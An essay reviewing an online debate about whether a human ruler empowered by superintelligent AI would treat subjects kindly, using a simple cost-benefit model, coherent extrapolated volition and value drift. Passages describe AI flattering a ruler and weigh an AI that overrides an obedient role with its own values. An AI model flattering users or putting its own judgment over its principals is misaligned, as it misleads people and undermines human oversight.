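Herd is encouraged that most people treat children and pets well despite having a lot of power over them. Pets are a mixed example, because people choose them, can give them away and have often bred them to suit human tastes. Breeders gave pugs flat faces, which many owners adore but which make it hard for the dogs to breathe. The owners love their dogs, so affection doesn't guarantee good treatment when the weaker side has no say. Cousin_it makes a similar point about people. A ruler who sincerely wanted to do good could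 put gay people through conversion therapy, or try to remake everyone according to his ideology, and nobody could stop him.

The two also disagree about the advice a ruler would get from AI. Cousin_it expects a ruler to reject any AI that second-guesses him and, with one that always agrees, to lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important or less real. Herd replies that an AI clever enough to run the world would flatter the ruler only if he asked it to. Self-deception is mostly unconscious, but the ruler would remember giving that order, and Herd doubts that the sort of person who seizes power would be weak enough to give it.

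But a ruler could get the same result without giving an order he would be ashamed of. He could ask for shorter reports, then for fewer complaints in the morning, then for a more constructive tone, and each request would seem sensible. Many participants in the project by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred the flattering AI without asking for flattery. Herd partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that people avoid those who raise painful questions and may tell their AI to flatter them for the same reason.

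Herd and cousin_it agree about rivalry more than they seem to. cousin_it argues that if several rulers compete, those who spend the most on ordinary people will fall behind, so the least caring will win. Herd also thinks rivalry would bring out the worst in rulers. They disagree about a single ruler with no rivals. cousin_it's best argument is that people already leave a lot of suffering in place that they could prevent with little sacrifice, such as homelessness in rich countries. He takes this as an upper limit on how good people are by nature. Herd answers that even a tiny leftover share of a superintelligent economy would be enormous, so the ruler would hardly have to be good at all.

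### A ruler who barely cares

Another reader objected that most people have no strong wish to improve morally. Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone's values to change, and that a ruler who cares about people's happiness even slightly more than he wants them to suffer only has to tell his AI to make their lives better.

This is a different argument from the one about purification, and it doesn't need secure power to improve anyone. It would hold even if power made the ruler much colder, as long as some goodwill remained. A simple model, with invented numbers, makes clear what it depends on. A ruler helps if

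w × b > c

where b is the benefit to his subjects, c is what helping costs him, and w is the weight he gives their welfare compared with his own. If w is 1, he cares about a subject as much as about himself. If it is 0, he doesn't care at all, and if it is negative, he wants the subject to suffer.

Suppose a network of clinics would bring his subjects 1,000 units of benefit. In a poor country the clinics cost him 100 units, so he builds them only if w is above 0.1. If superintelligent AI and robots do the work, the clinics cost him 1 unit, and he builds them if w is above 0.001.

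| Situation | w | Value to him of the benefit (w × b) | His cost (c) | Does he build the clinics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity, before he changes | 0.3 | 300 | 100 | Yes |
| Scarcity, after he has lost 99 percent of his concern | 0.003 | 3 | 100 | No |
| Abundance, after the same loss | 0.003 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Abundance, no concern left | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Abundance, slight ill will | −0.003 | −3 | 1 | No |

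In this example, power destroys almost all of the ruler's concern for other people, but under abundance his subjects still get their clinics. If the numbers are roughly right, the outcome depends on whether any concern survives and how many of his decisions it applies to, rather than on a moderate loss of empathy.

The last row is worse than it looks. A ruler with slight ill will gains 3 units of satisfaction if his subjects lose 1,000. If he must give up 100 units to take away their clinics, he won't bother, but if he must give up only 1, he will. Under abundance, he gives up as little to harm his subjects as to help them. Their welfare therefore depends heavily on whether w is slightly above or slightly below zero, whereas under scarcity he would have neglected them in both cases.

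The weight can also differ between groups. Herd accepts that a ruler may hold grudges against some people but expects his average attitude to be kind. Suppose w is 0.003 for 99 million people and −0.003 for a minority of one million. His average goodwill would be almost the same as before, but he would build clinics for the majority and close the minority's.

The inequality also assumes that the ruler compares the two sides, which he may never do. The experiments on perspective-taking suggest that powerful people overlook others mostly because they don't try. Paying attention also takes time, and AI reduces that time less than it reduces the price of a clinic. If thinking about the clinics takes an hour that the ruler would value at 5 units, the total with the clinics' price is 6, and a concern worth 3 units isn't enough. He could solve this problem with one general order telling his AI to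 carry out every project of this kind, since a thousand of them might then take up the same hour. But he would have to think of giving the order, and it would protect only the people he had in mind when he gave it.

Control over other people may be the most serious difficulty. A machine can supply food, medicine and palaces at almost no cost to the ruler, but if he enjoys being obeyed, then giving his subjects freedom costs him the very thing he wants. With k for the value he puts on that control, he gives up some of it only if

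w × b > c + k

Suppose the right to criticize him is also worth 1,000 units to his subjects and takes 1 unit to provide, and that being rid of criticism is worth 20 units to him. He now allows criticism only if w is above 0.021, 21 times the level at which he builds clinics. A ruler with a w of 0.003 would build the clinics but forbid criticism. Abundance doesn't reduce k. According to Guinote and Chen, people who want to dominate others are overrepresented at the top, so k may well be high in someone who has seized power.

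Herd has a partial answer. He lists a desire for adulation among the risks, but thinks that forced praise loses much of its appeal and that the simplest way to be loved is to make people's lives better. That may be true of a ruler who wants admiration, but it gives no reassurance about one who wants obedience. It also assumes that the ruler can't use his AI to change people's opinions directly. Herd considers that possibility and says it needn't do much harm in itself, but many of the ruler's subjects would surely disagree.

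Handgraaf and colleagues found that allocators gave more to powerless recipients than to weak ones, which is some evidence that w usually stays above zero when need disappears. But those allocators didn't have to give up any control.

### What would prompt a ruler to reflect

Herd's stronger claim is that the ruler would become a better person, given decades or centuries to reflect. He imagines a ruler who hears critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, asks his AI whether they have a point, and learns from the answer because he has nothing to fear from it. Herd thinks most people would rather spend eternity as a hero than as a villain if both were equally easy.

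A reader of the debate replied that comfort breeds complacency. He argues that people usually grow morally through hard work and unpleasant emotions, which they rarely seek out and face only when they have to. Many turn to self-improvement only after entertainment stops distracting them from what is wrong in their lives, and a superintelligent AI could provide distractions that never stop working. He imagines giving a three-year-old everything she asks for and no challenges she doesn't request. She might turn out well, he says, but nobody would expect her to become the best version of herself.

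Herd seems to assume that the ruler has some small chance each day of asking his AI to help him grow wiser, so that he will almost certainly ask eventually. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, for illustration, it would add up to about two in three over 30 years and to near certainty over a few centuries. But the ruler could first make a request that permanently prevents him from asking, such as having his doubts removed. If the chance of that were 3 in 10,000 each day, the chance that he ever asks for wisdom would be only one in four, however long he lives.

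The same reader doubts that reflection naturally leads people to the same values. Herd expects most people who think for long enough to settle on something like libertarian utilitarianism, in which everyone is free and well off and the ruler keeps a large share for his own projects. The reader replies that this is close to what Herd already believes. An AI that tended to point out contradictions might lead the ruler there, but another could tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian or a Christian. The outcome would then depend as much on the AI's training as on the ruler's character.

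These objections are strong against the idea that secure power reliably makes a ruler better, but they don't show that it makes him worse. A complacent ruler may stay as he was. If he started with a little goodwill and gave the right order early on, his subjects could do well even if he never learned anything.

### What a dictator would want on reflection

A related dispute is about what a ruler would want if he did reflect. Writers on LessWrong discuss it in terms of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Strictly, CEV combines the wishes of many people, but people also use the term for a single person's wishes.

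Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, applies the idea to a living autocrat. He thinks Putin has done terrible things, but guesses that Putin would want a world full of flourishing people if he had everything he wanted, no longer needed to hold on to Russia, and could learn any fact and make himself wiser. Habryka argues that autocrats have to buy off their allies and crush their rivals to survive, whether they enjoy it or not, and that they also have friends and people they love. He thinks reaching the top takes competence more than cruelty, so he guesses that Putin is crueler than about 90 percent of people, which is still within the ordinary human range. He adds that people tend to exaggerate how evil their enemies are.

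Habryka uses a low standard of comparison, a universe that is empty or follows inhuman values. A future could easily be better than that and still be much worse than what most people would choose. He also assumes that Putin would reflect, but one commenter expected that Putin, given absolute power, wouldn't reflect much or change his mind about anything important.

Others questioned whether cruelty is only a means to power. A commenter on Habryka's post argued that some people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake, and that this pleasure is different from being admired. Someone else suggested that a sadist wants the feeling, which a machine could give him without a victim. Habryka was doubtful, because the same reasoning would turn every human wish into a wish for pleasant feelings. But he thought few rulers would want victims in proportion to the size of their realm, and was over 90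 percent confident about Putin. The commenter answered that a selfish ruler might not want a large, happy civilization either, and might keep only a small circle of people who lived and died at his whim. The terror would then be on about the same scale as everything else in his realm.

In *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), a critic of Habryka argued that the result depends on which abilities a ruler gains first. If Hitler first gained perfect knowledge, he might realize he had been wrong about the Jews and be embarrassed, but if he could first rewrite his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before any fact could weaken it. The critic also doubted that indifferent people would improve, since someone who doesn't care about others has no reason to make himself care.

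One reply was that learning and changing aren't separate steps, because a person who fully understands that his hatred rests on false beliefs has already begun to lose it. But a man who enjoys feeling superior may go on enjoying it after he has learned that he isn't. Psychologists could study people who have left extremist movements to find out how often this happens.

The critic guessed very roughly that 5 to 50 percent of people would still want others to suffer after such a process. Commenters gave lower figures. One thought that about 1 percent of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure, and another that fewer than 5 percent would want suffering on a large scale. None of them had data. The share among rulers also depends on how much the struggle for power favors such people. If they are ten times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, 1 percent of the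 population becomes 9 percent of rulers, 5 percent becomes 34 percent, and 50 percent becomes 91 percent. This is a selection effect, but it determines how often w would start below zero.

The commenter who gave the 1 percent figure had also looked for rulers who inherited their thrones and lived without much pressure. About half seemed to have ruled well, and the rest had let the nobles around them pursue their own interests at the commoners' expense. Heirs are the right kind of case to look at because they don't have to fight their way up. But he didn't list the rulers or say what he counted as ruling well. Someone pointed out in reply that people have obvious reasons to say "the king is good but his advisers deceive him", whether or not it is true.

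### Slow drift

Erosion might also be too gradual for the ruler to notice. In a thought experiment known as Murder-Gandhi, someone pays Gandhi to take a pill that makes him very slightly more willing to kill, then offers him another. Each time, the good he can do with the money seems to outweigh the small change in him, and each pill makes the next one easier to accept. One commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* worried that a person who kept adjusting his own mind could likewise become, after many small changes, a psychopath who was content to be one.

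In the clinic model, the form of the drift matters more than its speed. Suppose the ruler's concern, w, starts at 0.3 and falls by 5 percent a year. He stops building clinics after about 21 years under scarcity and about 111 under abundance, but w never reaches zero, so he never becomes hostile. If w instead falls by a fixed 0.006 each year, he stops after 33 years under scarcity. Under abundance he continues for almost 50, but then his concern reaches zero and turns into ill will, which he has ample resources to act on. Either kind of drift would have more time to continue if the ruler's AI could extend his life. No study has followed powerful people for long enough to tell which pattern is closer to the truth, or whether there is any drift at all.

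For this reason, some LessWrong writers would rather trust an AI with its own moral values than one that obeys a human. An AI with its own values could object when the ruler's values began to worsen, while an obedient one would help him act on whatever he had come to want. Worse, he could use an obedient AI to change his own mind, then give it new instructions based on his changed views. But nobody knows how to give an AI the right values, and a small error could become permanent. People at least have some record of noticing their moral mistakes.

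Herd thinks that a sensible ruler would ask his AI to warn him about drift. A few commenters went further and designed safeguards for themselves. One would try each change to his mind for a while, then return to his old self and decide whether to keep it. Another would store a copy of his present self, which his future self would have to persuade before removing certain limits. He recognized that a future self who had become cleverer and crueler might win the argument. A short trial of a mental change would catch an obvious mistake before it did much damage, but slow drift would become visible only in a long trial, and by then the ruler would have lived for years as the person he was trying not to become.
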